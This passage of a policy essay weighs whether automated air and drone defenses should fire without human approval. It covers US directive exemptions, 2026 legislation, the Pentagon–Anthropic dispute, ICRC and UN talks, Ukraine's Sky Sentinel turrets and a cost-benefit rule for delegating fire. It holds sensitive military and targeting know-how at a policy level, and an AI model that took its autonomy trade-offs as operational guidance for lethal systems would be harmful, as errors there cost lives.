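It is less clear whether the exemption covers automatic fire at crewed aircraft. It seems to, because a fighter is equipment even with a pilot inside. If it does, a battery that may shoot down jets gets the same exemption as a gun that shoots only at missiles, though a mistake by the battery would be much worse.

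"Time-critical" has no numerical definition either. A missile 30 seconds away surely qualifies. A single drone 20 minutes away surely doesn't, though a large group of them might. A military service could describe a system as a defense against fast missiles, obtain the exemption, and field it where slow aircraft are far more common. Commanders need approval to use the system outside the exempt purposes, but enforcing that rule depends on someone noticing violations.

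The exemption also depends on what the weapon is for and who supervises it, not on how its software works. A service could therefore replace a supervised battery's fixed rules with a neural network without involving the three senior officials, as long as the battery's purpose stayed the same. The ordinary requirements for testing and legal review would still apply.

There are good reasons for the exemption. Armed forces have used such systems for decades, the targets are mostly machines, and a crew under attack has a strong claim to defend itself. But the Patriots that killed three allied airmen in 2003 were supervised systems protecting troops from missile attack, which is close to what the exemption describes. For systems that aren't exempt, senior reviewers must ask about training, displays and human judgment before fielding, and the Army got all three wrong with Patriot. Requiring those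 reviewers to approve any automatic mode that can engage crewed aircraft would close much of this gap in review, while a gun that can fire only at missiles could stay exempt.

### US policy in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine for choosing targets, without announcing it. The doctrine says future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them, and it keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement whatever tools they use.

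The doctrine mainly covers planned strikes, and the US military addresses air defense in separate publications, so the doctrine doesn't by itself permit a battery to fire automatically. It describes an expected future, and the directive still determines which weapons need approval.

President Trump's June memorandum set an early September deadline for revising the directive. That deadline has passed, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the approval rules.

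*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor their results and correct them. CSIS wants the new directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system to include software that selects targets and directs weapons, even if the software is not part of any one weapon. A program that assigns targets to several launchers would then count as a weapon system if it could select and engage targets without an operator. So would any other military software agent that can do this. A small working group might therefore face many more reviews, although CSIS also wants the military to move faster.

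Congress may write some of these rules into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. The bill would put the directive's review process into statute, so that a later secretary of defense could not drop it by changing department policy. It would also require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way to stop an engagement, and records of how they selected targets.

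The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This could matter more for air defense than the general language about human judgment because, if crews report near misses honestly, the records would begin to show how often supervisors stop wrong shots.

The requirement for human supervision could be a problem for boost-phase missile defense, where waiting for a human decision means buying thousands more interceptors. How much of a problem would depend largely on whether an officer who can cancel a shot after launch counts as supervising it.

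The House committee's version mostly tells the Pentagon to update the directive and leaves the department more discretion. Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate text would get through Congress. He also noted that the Senate bill would give the Pentagon's independent test office more work, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to work toward a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate bill contains a similar proposal. Such a command could combine experience that the services now keep separate, but it would have an interest in fielding more autonomous weapons, which is a reason to leave approvals to someone else.

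### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who may set limits beyond those in the law. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic's terms prohibited fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the company refused to remove those limits, Liang writes, the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against it in February and March. Anthropic sued the administration in March.

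Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because it held that the technology was not yet reliable enough and, NDTV reports, that humans should make the final decision to use force. Testing could in principle resolve the first objection, at least for a narrow task such as recognizing ballistic missiles. The second would apply even if the machine made fewer mistakes than people, and it would rule out the kind of automatic fire that navies have used since around 1980.

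The Pentagon's position also has merit, because elected governments and their officials are accountable for national defense, and a supplier that can forbid a use may do so at a bad moment. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit for autonomous weapons, because no treaty specifically restricts them. The directive, which does restrict them, is a policy that the department can rewrite or waive.

Liang and NDTV don't report what either side said about missile or drone defense. People disagree about whether "fully autonomous" covers a supervised battery in automatic mode, so a contract would need to define the phrase and specify whether an officer with four seconds to cancel a shot counts as human control.

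### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The ICRC wants governments to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, which includes an automatic air defense gun. But the ICRC's proposals would not affect most missile defense. Its August working paper asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or whose target profile represents people. It would limit the others to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

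The limit would allow autonomous fire at tanks and warships, which have crews, so it would presumably also allow it at a fighter jet. It would exclude an airliner carrying troops, which is military only by use. Small drones are harder to classify. A factory-built attack drone is plainly a weapon, but a shop-bought quadcopter with a grenade tied to it is arguably military only by use. An automatic gun also can't easily tell that quadcopter from a journalist's drone. An exception for drones that are visibly armed or attacking would help, but it would require better sensors.

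The ICRC also supports a draft rule against using autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. A gun that fires only at fast, low objects heading for its ship should satisfy this rule. A weapon that relies on a learned classifier would have more difficulty, particularly with the draft's requirement that its operation be explainable, because nobody wrote the classifier's rules.

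Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts adopted a report with possible elements of new rules on September 4, 2026, according to a UN transcript. The convention's members met in Geneva from November 16 and finished early on November 21.

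Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement", though the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a treaty. New rules on automatic air defense are therefore unlikely before late 2028.

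The conference works by consensus, so a few states can block the others. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding text. According to the ICRC, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October that called for negotiations.

Ukraine and Russia both rely heavily on drones in their war. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol on autonomous weapons or were open to one, while Russia obstructed stricter limits by dragging out the UN talks. CSIS describes Russia as the country closest to having a drone that can carry out a whole attack by itself. Ukraine routinely uses narrower AI functions, such as target recognition and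 navigation assistance. Its openness to a protocol suggests that heavy dependence on military AI doesn't force a government to reject binding rules. Israel relies on Iron Dome, but the ICRC's proposals would allow automatic fire at rockets, so protecting Iron Dome is not a strong reason for Israel to oppose them.

China took a narrower approach in 2022, when it proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. To count as unacceptable, a weapon must have several features at once, including that nobody can stop it once it has started. Almost any battery with a working stop control would fall outside the ban, even if its crew had only two seconds to use it.

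### A five-second minimum

ARI, a US advocacy group that works on AI policy, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Operational commanders could waive the requirement if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay.

The best argument for this is that a commander would have to explain why a weapon can't wait for a human decision, instead of a critic having to explain why it should. A delay is also easier to check than "appropriate human judgment", because an inspector can read it from the system's log.

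The five-second figure is poorly supported. ARI says that people need about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that more time helps until about seven. Its evidence includes a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, who see the road itself when they look up, whereas an air defender sees symbols that software has already labelled. ARI also says an operator with ten seconds or less can't process and override a recommendation. If that is right, five seconds is too short to serve the rule's purpose. ARI does call five seconds a bare minimum and says operators also need training and displays that show the basis of a recommendation.

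Past mistakes suggest that such a rule would seldom have helped. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds and lacked the information to use the time well, so a five-second rule might have changed nothing. The Iranian operator who fired at Flight 752 reportedly had ten seconds. People on the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* had minutes. The best case for the rule is the F/A-18 that a Patriot destroyed in April 2003, when a launcher fired as soon as its crew made it ready. A five-second countdown on the screen might have shown the tactical director what his order had done.

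The rule would hinder defense against a single missile only slightly, since even the officer facing the faster missile in the earlier example has 19 seconds to approve a shot. For boost-phase defense against ten solid-fueled North Korean missiles, waiting five seconds would raise the number of interceptors needed by roughly 12%, or about 1,900, if the effect of waiting follows the pattern in the physicists' figures.

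ARI's proposal doesn't specify whether the countdowns for several drones run one at a time or all at once. If forty drones arrive together and the guns have 160 seconds, one operator who gives each drone its own five seconds can deal with only 32. If all forty countdowns run at once, the rule doesn't cause any drones to get through, but the operator has only an eighth of a second per drone, so the countdown is a formality.

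If the exception for time-critical defense covered whole systems, it would remove most air defense from the rule, because automatic modes in air defense exist mainly to counter time-critical attacks. A Patriot battery would be exempt when firing at a slow, unidentified aircraft as well as at a ballistic missile.

Congress could instead have the software decide shot by shot whether the exception applies. The software already estimates when the target will arrive and the latest time at which a launch would still be useful. It could impose the delay only when at least five seconds remain before that time. A slow aircraft would then always get the delay, whichever battery was tracking it. But the calculation relies on the track and its label. The battery misidentified the Tornado as a missile diving at its radar, so it would probably have treated the jet as time-critical and skipped the delay.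 Congress could therefore allow the exception only where a second source confirms that the object is a missile, or where commanders have established that no friendly aircraft are in the area.

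## AI in defense against drones

Many people consider small drones the easiest case for delegating the decision to fire, because shooting one down kills no pilot and so seems to call for less caution than shooting down a jet. They add that drones are cheap and too numerous for the soldiers available to shoot at them all, and that a gun with a range of about a kilometer can do little harm far away. In an opinion piece on Ukraine, The Cipher Brief argues that requiring a person to approve every interception in a mass attack can lead to more deaths than supervised automatic fire.

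Russia launched about 63,000 attack drones at Ukraine in the first nine months of 2026, or some 230 a day, according to 24h's *Tiết lộ siêu vũ khí mới của Ukraine*. Many were versions of the Shahed, an Iranian-designed propeller drone that explodes on impact. Since late summer, Russia has also attacked Kyiv with large numbers of faster, jet-powered drones such as the Geran-5.

### Shooting down a drone by hand

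The Kyiv Independent's *With Kyiv’s air defense crews as they race to keep up* describes a three-man crew that hunts drones outside the capital with a truck-mounted heavy machine gun. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, by Grigoraș and Mușat, divides drone defense into four stages, and the crew's work fits them.

1. Detect. Radar stations pick up the drone, and a command post sends the crew its direction, height and distance.
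2. Identify. The crew searches the sky with a thermal camera. The drone is rarely exactly where the radar put it, and cloud can hide it.
3. Decide. The crew acts on the command post's orders and may fire only within its assigned sector, which protects civilians and friendly aircraft.
4. Defeat. The gunner works out how far ahead of the drone to aim, and fires. One soldier says he has about five seconds to hit it.

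The soldiers find the aiming harder than the firing. For a drone that crosses in front of the gun,

distance to aim ahead = drone speed × distance to drone ÷ bullet speed.

If the bullets average 700 m/s and the drone is 1 km away, the gunner must aim about 71 m ahead of a propeller drone flying at 50 m/s, and 214 m ahead of a jet drone flying at 150 m/s. If he misjudges the speed by 10%, he misses the propeller drone by 7 m and the jet drone by 21 m. A computer with a rangefinder can measure the speed and correct the aim many times a second, so automation saves the most time in finding the drone and aiming.

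An operator can have time to approve a target before an automated gun needs to fire. If a radar tracks a jet drone from 10 km away, the operator has a minute to approve the target before it comes within 1 km of the gun, and can then leave the gun to fire when the drone is in range. The drone covers the last kilometer in less than seven seconds, which is a good reason to automate the aiming but not, by itself, a reason to delegate the decision to fire. The case for delegation is stronger when a drone appears late from behind buildings, or when dozens arrive together and an operator can't check them all.

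Grigoraș and Mușat, of Romania's Land Forces Academy, favor a similar division of labor, in which a person keeps final authority over identification while software chooses the weapon and engages the targets the person has confirmed. Their claim that the automated part would be free of human error is too strong, since people write and configure the software.

### Sky Sentinel

Sky Sentinel is a Ukrainian robotic turret that usually carries the same kind of machine gun as the crew's truck. On October 4, 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Kyiv had at least 12 automatic turrets and that the surrounding region would get eight more. RBC-Ukraine's *В Киеве работает более 12 турелей Sky Sentinel* reports that the developer's name is secret and that the Air Force confirmed the turrets are Sky Sentinels. Soldiers set up the turret and connect it to a radar. The turret then finds the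 drone with its camera, tracks it, calculates where to aim and opens fire.

Accounts conflict on whether a person must approve the shot. ITC.ua's *Hunter of «Shahed»* reported in 2025 that the turret requires human authorization before it fires. But Militarnyi's *Sky Sentinel* reports that the developers told a Ukrainian outlet it does everything "all on its own", from detection to firing. Adevărul's *Primul grup privat de apărare aeriană doboară o dronă „Shahed” deasupra Harkovului* says that in footage Ukraine's defense minister published in March 2026, the turret destroyed its targets without an operator directly intervening. Footage from Ukraine's 1021st air defense brigade, published in October, shows a version mounted on a vehicle, with a monitor and control panel for an operator inside.

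All of this could be true if crews can choose between modes, or if "without intervention" refers only to aiming. Remarks by Yurii Ihnat, the Air Force spokesman, don't make clear whether either explanation is right. CNA's *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* quotes him, in translation, as telling AFP that the turrets use AI to "eliminate the human factor". In The Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones*, he credits AI with eliminating human *error* and refers to targeting. A turret that aims by itself but waits for a button press would fit only the second version.

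The evidence on performance comes almost entirely from people with a stake in the weapon. In 2025 an officer told Business Insider that a Sky Sentinel had shot down at least six drones (DroneXL, 2025), in six engagements, according to 24h. Even if he counted every engagement, six hits out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%. The targets were Shaheds, which are easier to hit than jet drones. In October 2026 Ihnat said that the turrets had also shot down jet drones, including Geran-5s, but the reports of his remarks don't include the number of misses.

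Ihnat said that the turret has a range of a little over a kilometer and needs favorable conditions and a suitable angle of approach. He admitted in Infobae's *Ucrania incorpora armas robóticas con Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) that he had been very skeptical. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) also lists short range and bad weather as weaknesses, but recommends that the Army adopt similar low-cost systems.

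The short range also means that the turrets can defend bridges and power stations but not a whole city. The developers estimate that 10 to 30 turrets, at about $150,000 each, can protect a city. But a turret with a range of 1 km covers about 3 square kilometers, so Kyiv's 12 cover less than 5% of the city, and 30 would cover about 11%. Many jet drones also fly too high for a machine gun to reach until they descend on their targets.

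### Interceptor drones

Ukraine also sends small drones to ram attacking drones or explode beside them. Until recently, these interceptors brought down most of the Shaheds, but most existing models are too slow to catch jet drones, The Kyiv Independent reports. Ukrainian firms are developing jet-powered interceptors but probably can't build enough of them, because Western suppliers don't make cheap jet engines in large numbers.

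Drone models differ in how they divide work between person and machine. The Cipher Brief reports that full autonomy is rare in Ukraine's systems and that they mostly use autonomy to navigate through jamming, avoid collisions or guide the drone in its final approach, rather than to choose targets. An operator who picks the target and lets the drone steer itself for the last few seconds has approved the engagement, much as a crew does when it fires a homing missile.

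The Octopus interceptor is an exception because its designers intend it to detect and destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief describes this as supervised autonomy under rules that people set beforehand. This describes only the design, not how often Octopus hits its target, how often it chases the wrong drone, or whether crews use it without approving each interception.

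One safety advantage of an interceptor over a gun is that an operator with a working link can call it off in flight. But an interceptor that chooses its own targets can hit the wrong one much farther away than a turret can.

### People below and other aircraft nearby

A Shahed drone carries no crew, but shooting one down can endanger people on the ground. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a Ukrainian reserve officer interviewed in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026), warns that a falling drone's warhead can explode at window height. Officials have told Kyiv's residents to keep away from windows when the turrets fire.

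At 500 rounds a minute, a five-second burst contains about 42 bullets, and any that miss can travel more than 6 km, so the gun can do harm well beyond its effective range. Software can reduce this danger without making the decision to fire, by blocking shots at low angles or in directions where there are houses behind the drone. A gun on a bridge may also be able to fire along the river.

The argument that a machine may fire at drones because nobody is aboard is weaker than it looks, because the machine must first establish from a track and a picture that the target is a drone. A camera can often show this at 1 km, which gives short-range guns an advantage over missiles that hit targets beyond visual range. But some drones look the same as crewed aircraft. In 2024 Ukraine attacked a site deep inside Russia with A-22 light aircraft converted to fly without a pilot and packed with explosives.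 A Russian classifier trained to label the A-22 as a drone would also apply that label to an A-22 with two people aboard.

Few civilian aircraft fly over Ukraine, which closed its airspace to them in 2022, but its own fighters are often close to the drones. Ukraine relies mainly on F-16s against jet drones, and their pilots often have to use cannons because they have so few missiles. Báo Mới's *Ukraine lần đầu dùng hệ thống súng máy kết hợp AI* points out that this brings them closer to exploding drones and ground fire. A turret that fires at anything fast and low could hit an F-16 that follows a drone down. Automatic fire should therefore stop whenever a friendly jet enters the turret's sector, which requires the turret to receive the jet's position in time.

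Mistakes about friendly *drones* are much easier to accept. If a turret destroys a Ukrainian interceptor that was chasing the same Shahed, the army loses some equipment and perhaps the chance to stop that Shahed, but no one is aboard the interceptor. The argument from uncrewed targets holds in this case. A commander could reasonably allow automatic fire wherever the only friendly objects in the air are drones and the ground below is empty.

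### Cheap drones, decoys and scarce crews

The drones are numerous, but they are no longer all cheap or simple. According to 24h, Ukrainian experts estimate that a modern jet Shahed costs $100,000 to $200,000, about the price of a Sky Sentinel turret. A speaker in CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire* says some Shaheds can carry air-to-air missiles, exchange data with one another, send video back to Russia and take instructions from an operator there. An operator who discovers where a turret is can steer the next drone around it, so a turret that works well in October may be less effective by spring.

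Decoys do more harm to defenders who rely on scarce missiles than to those who rely on guns. Missiles are scarce in the United States too. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Moves To Speed C-UAS Use In The Homeland, Expands JIATF’s Roles* cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the country has probably used between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025. Machine-gun ammunition costs far less than missiles, so shooting at a decoy wastes little money and a commander needs less certainty before allowing the shot.

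The gun can still run out of bullets during a raid. If it holds 400 rounds and fires five-second bursts, it is empty after nine bursts. Russia could send nine decoys first, then a real drone while soldiers are reloading. Each decoy also occupies the gun for several seconds, and another drone may pass in that time. An operator who can see the whole raid may do better by not firing at the first few objects, though software could do the same if programmed to.

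Ukraine is severely short of soldiers. Its defense minister has disclosed that 200,000 troops are absent without leave, and The Cipher Brief reports that frontline units have only 50% to 60% of their authorized strength. Automated turrets reduce the need for soldiers mainly by aiming themselves. A turret does the work of the gunner and the observer, and one person in a shelter could approve targets for several turrets, although soldiers would still have to move, repair and reload them. Removing the person who approves targets saves few additional soldiers and helps mainly in a large raid, when waiting for approval lets drones through.

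Private companies are another source of crews. Adevărul reports that a private group near Kharkiv used a Sky Sentinel to shoot down a Shahed and a reconnaissance drone, and that 13 more groups were preparing. The group works within the Air Force's command system, so companies can take part in air defense without deciding what to shoot at. But if the turret fires without human approval, the Air Force controls it mainly through its settings and the order to switch it on.

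### MADIS and General Gainey's requirements

The US Marine Corps mounts a more versatile system, the Marine Air Defense Integrated System (MADIS), on vehicles. It has a radar with all-round coverage, visible-light and infrared cameras, a jammer, Stinger heat-seeking missiles and a 30 mm cannon, according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*. Its software tracks targets much faster than a person can. In March 2025 the company Anduril won a $200 million contract to make MADIS more autonomous and to add a small drone that hunts other drones.

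Defense One reported that the Marines had recently begun training with MADIS, but gave no hit rates or results for the upgrade. It also did not say whether a Marine must approve each shot. "Greater autonomy" could mean that software points the cameras and recommends a weapon, or that it fires the weapon itself.

In August 2025 Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who led the Pentagon's joint missile defense command, said he wanted such systems to "accurately discriminate the threat, positively ID the threat", and then select the right interceptor or a non-explosive means such as jamming. Defense One presents these abilities, along with trustworthiness, as what a system needs before it can shoot without involving a human. Gainey called this a goal, and the article includes no error rate at which human involvement could end.

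Sky Sentinel comes closest to the first ability, since its developers say it should distinguish a bird from a Shahed. Telling a Shahed from a decoy, or a Russian drone from a Ukrainian one, is much harder. Positive identification is harder still for objects that carry no military transponder, so a turret has to depend on the radar network for it. MADIS needs the third ability because a missile suits a distant drone and a jammer has no effect on a drone that flies without a radio link or satellite navigation. Sky Sentinel has only one weapon, so it doesn't need this ability. The published results don't show that either system has all three abilities.

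Gainey put more weight on giving the defense additional sensors, intelligence and people than on autonomy. Better sensors would also improve the information that his three requirements depend on, whoever makes the final decision.

### The November 2026 guidance

Since then the Pentagon has worked to get drone defenses to bases faster. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued his September memorandum as a corrected copy dated November 5. The small correction sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's lawyers through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates US drone defense, instead of through a deputy general counsel for uncrewed systems.

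Newsroom America's *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) reports that a military service may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials must also use relevant test results and approvals from other services and agencies. According to Vincent's *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (2026), the task force will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures. This could prevent a lot of duplicated work and spread news of a fault faster.

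Whether a system gets a new review depends largely on what officials count as the same use. A jammer that passed its tests in a desert may be identical to one at a base beside an airport, but there were no airliners' navigation receivers in the desert for it to disrupt. Officials can order a new review if they treat the move as a material change. Otherwise, they approve the jammer on evidence that leaves out its main danger.

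Hegseth has made it harder for officials to refuse approval. They must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, and a rejection also needs a signed explanation, according to ExecutiveGov. If 30 days pass without a decision, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. Where tests suggest a low or manageable risk, approvers are to issue interim or time-limited permission so that operators can use the system while others finish the paperwork. This gives an official with doubts a reason to approve a system for six months rather than reject it, which limits the risk only if the permission expires.

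The memorandum also orders a single department-wide process for connecting tested drone defenses to military networks, and a review of how units obtain radio frequencies. It does not change the rules on using the weapons, including those under the federal law on the military's defense of certain domestic sites.

### A front line and a domestic airport

A separate policy, which Hegseth signed in December 2025, did give commanders in the United States more discretion. They may now act against drones beyond their bases' fence lines, and the task force's director said that an unauthorized flight is a surveillance threat even before it reaches the perimeter (Smith (2026), in *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations*).

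Targets can be hard to identify in peacetime. On February 9, 2026, US border officers at Fort Bliss, an Army post in El Paso, Texas, fired a borrowed military laser at what they took for drug cartel drones. The targets were metallic party balloons, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*. Nobody had coordinated the firing with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport.

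People made that mistake, so it doesn't show that software would do worse. A program could have compared the objects' movement with the wind, since a balloon drifts and a drone usually doesn't. But an automatic laser with loose criteria might have fired at the balloons just as readily, and might have repeated the mistake with later ones.

The FAA and the Pentagon have since tested a laser at White Sands in New Mexico, and the FAA concluded that it posed minimal risk to air traffic. The test helps show whether the beam endangers a passing airliner, but it doesn't address the error at El Paso, where the laser's users misidentified the target. The U.S. Department of War's *Site Selections Announced for Directed-Energy Counter-Drone Program* reports that the Pentagon chose Fort Bliss and four other bases for a trial of lasers and high-powered microwaves.

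In November 2026 five federal departments signed an agreement on testing and using drone defenses in the United States. The FAA will assess the risks of proposed systems and can restrict airspace if it wants more protection, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026). Jamming a drone can also disrupt an airliner's radar, radio or satellite navigation. The departments did not publish the agreement's text, so outsiders can't check how quickly the FAA must respond or whether it can veto a system.

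The same turret or jammer would thus work under very different conditions in Kyiv and at an American airport.

| | Kyiv during a raid | A US airport on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| Likely identity of an unknown small object | Attack drone or decoy | Hobby drone, police drone, bird or balloon |
| Crewed aircraft nearby | Ukrainian fighters | Airliners, helicopters and light aircraft |
| Probable cost of holding fire | Deaths or a damaged bridge | Delayed flights |
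| Alternative to shooting | Another layer of defense, if one is in range | Stop takeoffs and landings and find the drone's pilot |

So few of the objects flying near an airport are hostile that, even with an accurate classifier, most of those labeled "hostile" would be harmless. Controllers can also gain time by holding airliners away from the runway, whereas defenders in Kyiv cannot hold back an incoming Geran-5 drone. Automatic detection and tracking are useful at airports, but the case for automatic fire is very weak.

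The hardest domestic case is a drone that heads for a crowd. DefenseScoop quotes an FBI official who is planning for drones with explosive, biological or chemical payloads, and for harmless ones that set off a stampede. A stadium guard might have only seconds to decide whether to fire, as a gunner near Kyiv does, but would know much less about what is approaching. Shooting the drone down over the stands could also drop its payload on the crowd. Organizers can reduce the need for that decision by closing the airspace before the event and placing sensors and interceptors far enough out to stop a drone over empty ground.

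## Weighing whether to delegate the decision to fire

A rough calculation can show why automatic fire may make sense in Kyiv but not at an American airport. Automating the decision to fire usually means that fewer attackers get through, but more harmless aircraft may come under fire.

### A simple rule

The rule below is an illustration, not a formula that any armed force is known to use. It compares the losses when the machine fires by itself with the losses when a person approves each shot. Delegate if

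hostile tracks × reduction in leaker rate × loss per leaker > harmless tracks × increase in false-engagement rate × loss per false engagement.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a more general version of this calculation for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. It uses how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, the prior probability of a failure, the harm from wrong decisions, and the benefit of right ones. The calculation is needed only when the machine makes fewer errors of one kind than the crew but more of the other, because then the harm from misses has to be compared with the harm from false alarms.

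Suppose the machine cuts the leaker rate by 0.2, stopping 20 more of every 100 attackers than the crew would. It also raises the false-engagement rate by 0.01, firing on one more of every 100 harmless tracks.

A ship faces 20 missiles, with 2 harmless tracks nearby. On average, delegating stops 4 more missiles from getting through (20 × 0.2) and adds 0.02 false engagements (2 × 0.01). Delegating is therefore better unless a false engagement is at least 200 times as bad as a missile getting through.

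In a quiet sector with an expected 0.01 missiles and 1,000 harmless tracks a day, delegating to the same machine prevents 0.002 leakers a day and adds 10 false engagements. Delegation is worthwhile there only if a false engagement is less than 0.0002 times as bad as a leaker, meaning that 5,000 false engagements would do less harm than one leaker.

With these break-even ratios, the commander often doesn't have to decide how much a life is worth. If a missile hit would kill about 30 sailors, a ratio of 200 puts the break-even loss at 6,000 people, far more than any airliner carries. In the quiet sector, the break-even loss is 0.006 deaths, so shooting down even one pilot would far exceed it. People with very different values could agree on both cases, but they would argue about a sector with 2 missiles and 40 harmless tracks, where the ratio is exactly 1. If the harmless tracks are airliners,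 the commander should keep the decision, but if they are the army's own small drones, she can probably delegate it.

### What the rule leaves out

Commanders have to estimate the two rates from tests that may not match the place or the threat they face. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the machine raises the false-engagement rate by 0.001 and a 10% chance that a hidden fault raises it by 0.1. The average increase is still about 0.01, so the rule gives nearly the same answer as before. But almost all the expected harm now comes from the hidden fault, so running the machine for a week with its launchers disconnected, which could expose the fault, could be more useful than refining the calculation.

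The rates also change with the situation. An officer who faces one slow missile may do as well as the machine, but nobody can check 20 fast ones. Using the same 0.2 in both examples therefore makes delegation in the quiet sector look better than it is. Losses don't simply add up either, because a third hit does little more harm if two have already sunk the ship.

An enemy who learns that the machine fires by itself will look for ways to fool it. If decoys and disguises cut the machine's advantage in defending the ship from 0.2 to 0.05 and raise the extra false engagements from 0.01 to 0.05, the break-even ratio falls from 200 to 10. At 30 deaths per missile hit, a ratio of 10 equals 300 deaths, about as many as on one full airliner. The enemy can also exploit human control by sending more missiles at once than the crew can approve shots against. The commander therefore needs to estimate the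 rates for an enemy who knows which mode she has chosen.

The rule also treats the lives of sailors and passengers as interchangeable. Many people would object that sailors have accepted some risk and passengers have not. A commander could respond by setting a ceiling, such as no automatic fire whenever it adds more than a 1% chance of a false engagement. This would still trade sailors' lives against passengers' lives, but less openly. On the ship, automatic fire adds about a 2% chance, so the ceiling would forbid it and four more missiles would get through.

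### Escalation

A mistaken shot can also start or widen a war. Suppose the harmless tracks near the ship belong to a nuclear-armed country outside the fighting, and that shooting one down might lead to a war that kills a million people. With the earlier figures, delegation is not worthwhile if the chance of such a war exceeds 0.6% per mistaken shot. Nobody can tell whether that chance is 0.1% or 1%, so the rule can't be used to decide whether to delegate in this case.

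Holding fire can lead to escalation too. A missile that kills 200 sailors may push a government to retaliate when it would otherwise have waited. If a leaker is as likely as a false engagement to set off the larger war, the calculation again favors delegation on the ship, because delegation prevents 200 leakers for every false engagement it adds.

A correct identification does not always justify a shot either. De Greef and Arciszewski point out in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* that tracks labelled hostile do not necessarily attack, and a ship may need to destroy them only in rare cases of clear hostile intent. The rule treats every hostile track as an attacker. During a standoff, an enemy patrol plane that comes close to watch the ship counts as hostile, but shooting it down could be a grave mistake. A person can send a warning, ask a superior or let the plane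 pass, while software can do so only if someone has anticipated the case.

The most dangerous period may come after the alert level rises and before any shooting starts. Commanders then expect more attacks, which favors automatic fire, but a mistake is also more likely to start the war they fear. One answer is to fire automatically at missiles but require human approval to fire at aircraft, as Aegis already allows. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for uncrewed naval boats. Planners can lock critical tasks, such as escalatory actions, to human approval, so that nobody can switch them to autonomous execution during the mission.

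### Delegating part of the decision

A commander can thus delegate the decision to fire for some shots and keep it for others. She can limit automatic fire by target class, zone, duration or alert level, and use the same rule to see how much each limit helps.

In the quiet sector, suppose missiles come only in raids of 20, so an average of 0.01 a day means one raid every 2,000 days. Of the 1,000 harmless tracks a day, 10 are as fast and low as a missile. Four fifths of the missiles come from the sea, as do 2 of those 10 tracks. An hour-long alert begins just before every raid, and a false alert occurs once every 100 days.

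| When the machine may fire by itself | Missiles a day | Harmless tracks a day | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time, at any kind of track | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.0002 |
| Only at fast, low objects | 0.01 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Also only towards the sea | 0.008 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Also only during an alert | 0.008 | 0.0009 | about 180 |

With all three limits, automatic fire in the quiet sector is nearly as easy to justify as on the ship. The alert makes most of the difference because it excludes nearly all the harmless traffic but few of the missiles. If the alert warned of only half the raids, the ratio would still be about 90, but the machine would not fire automatically during the other half.

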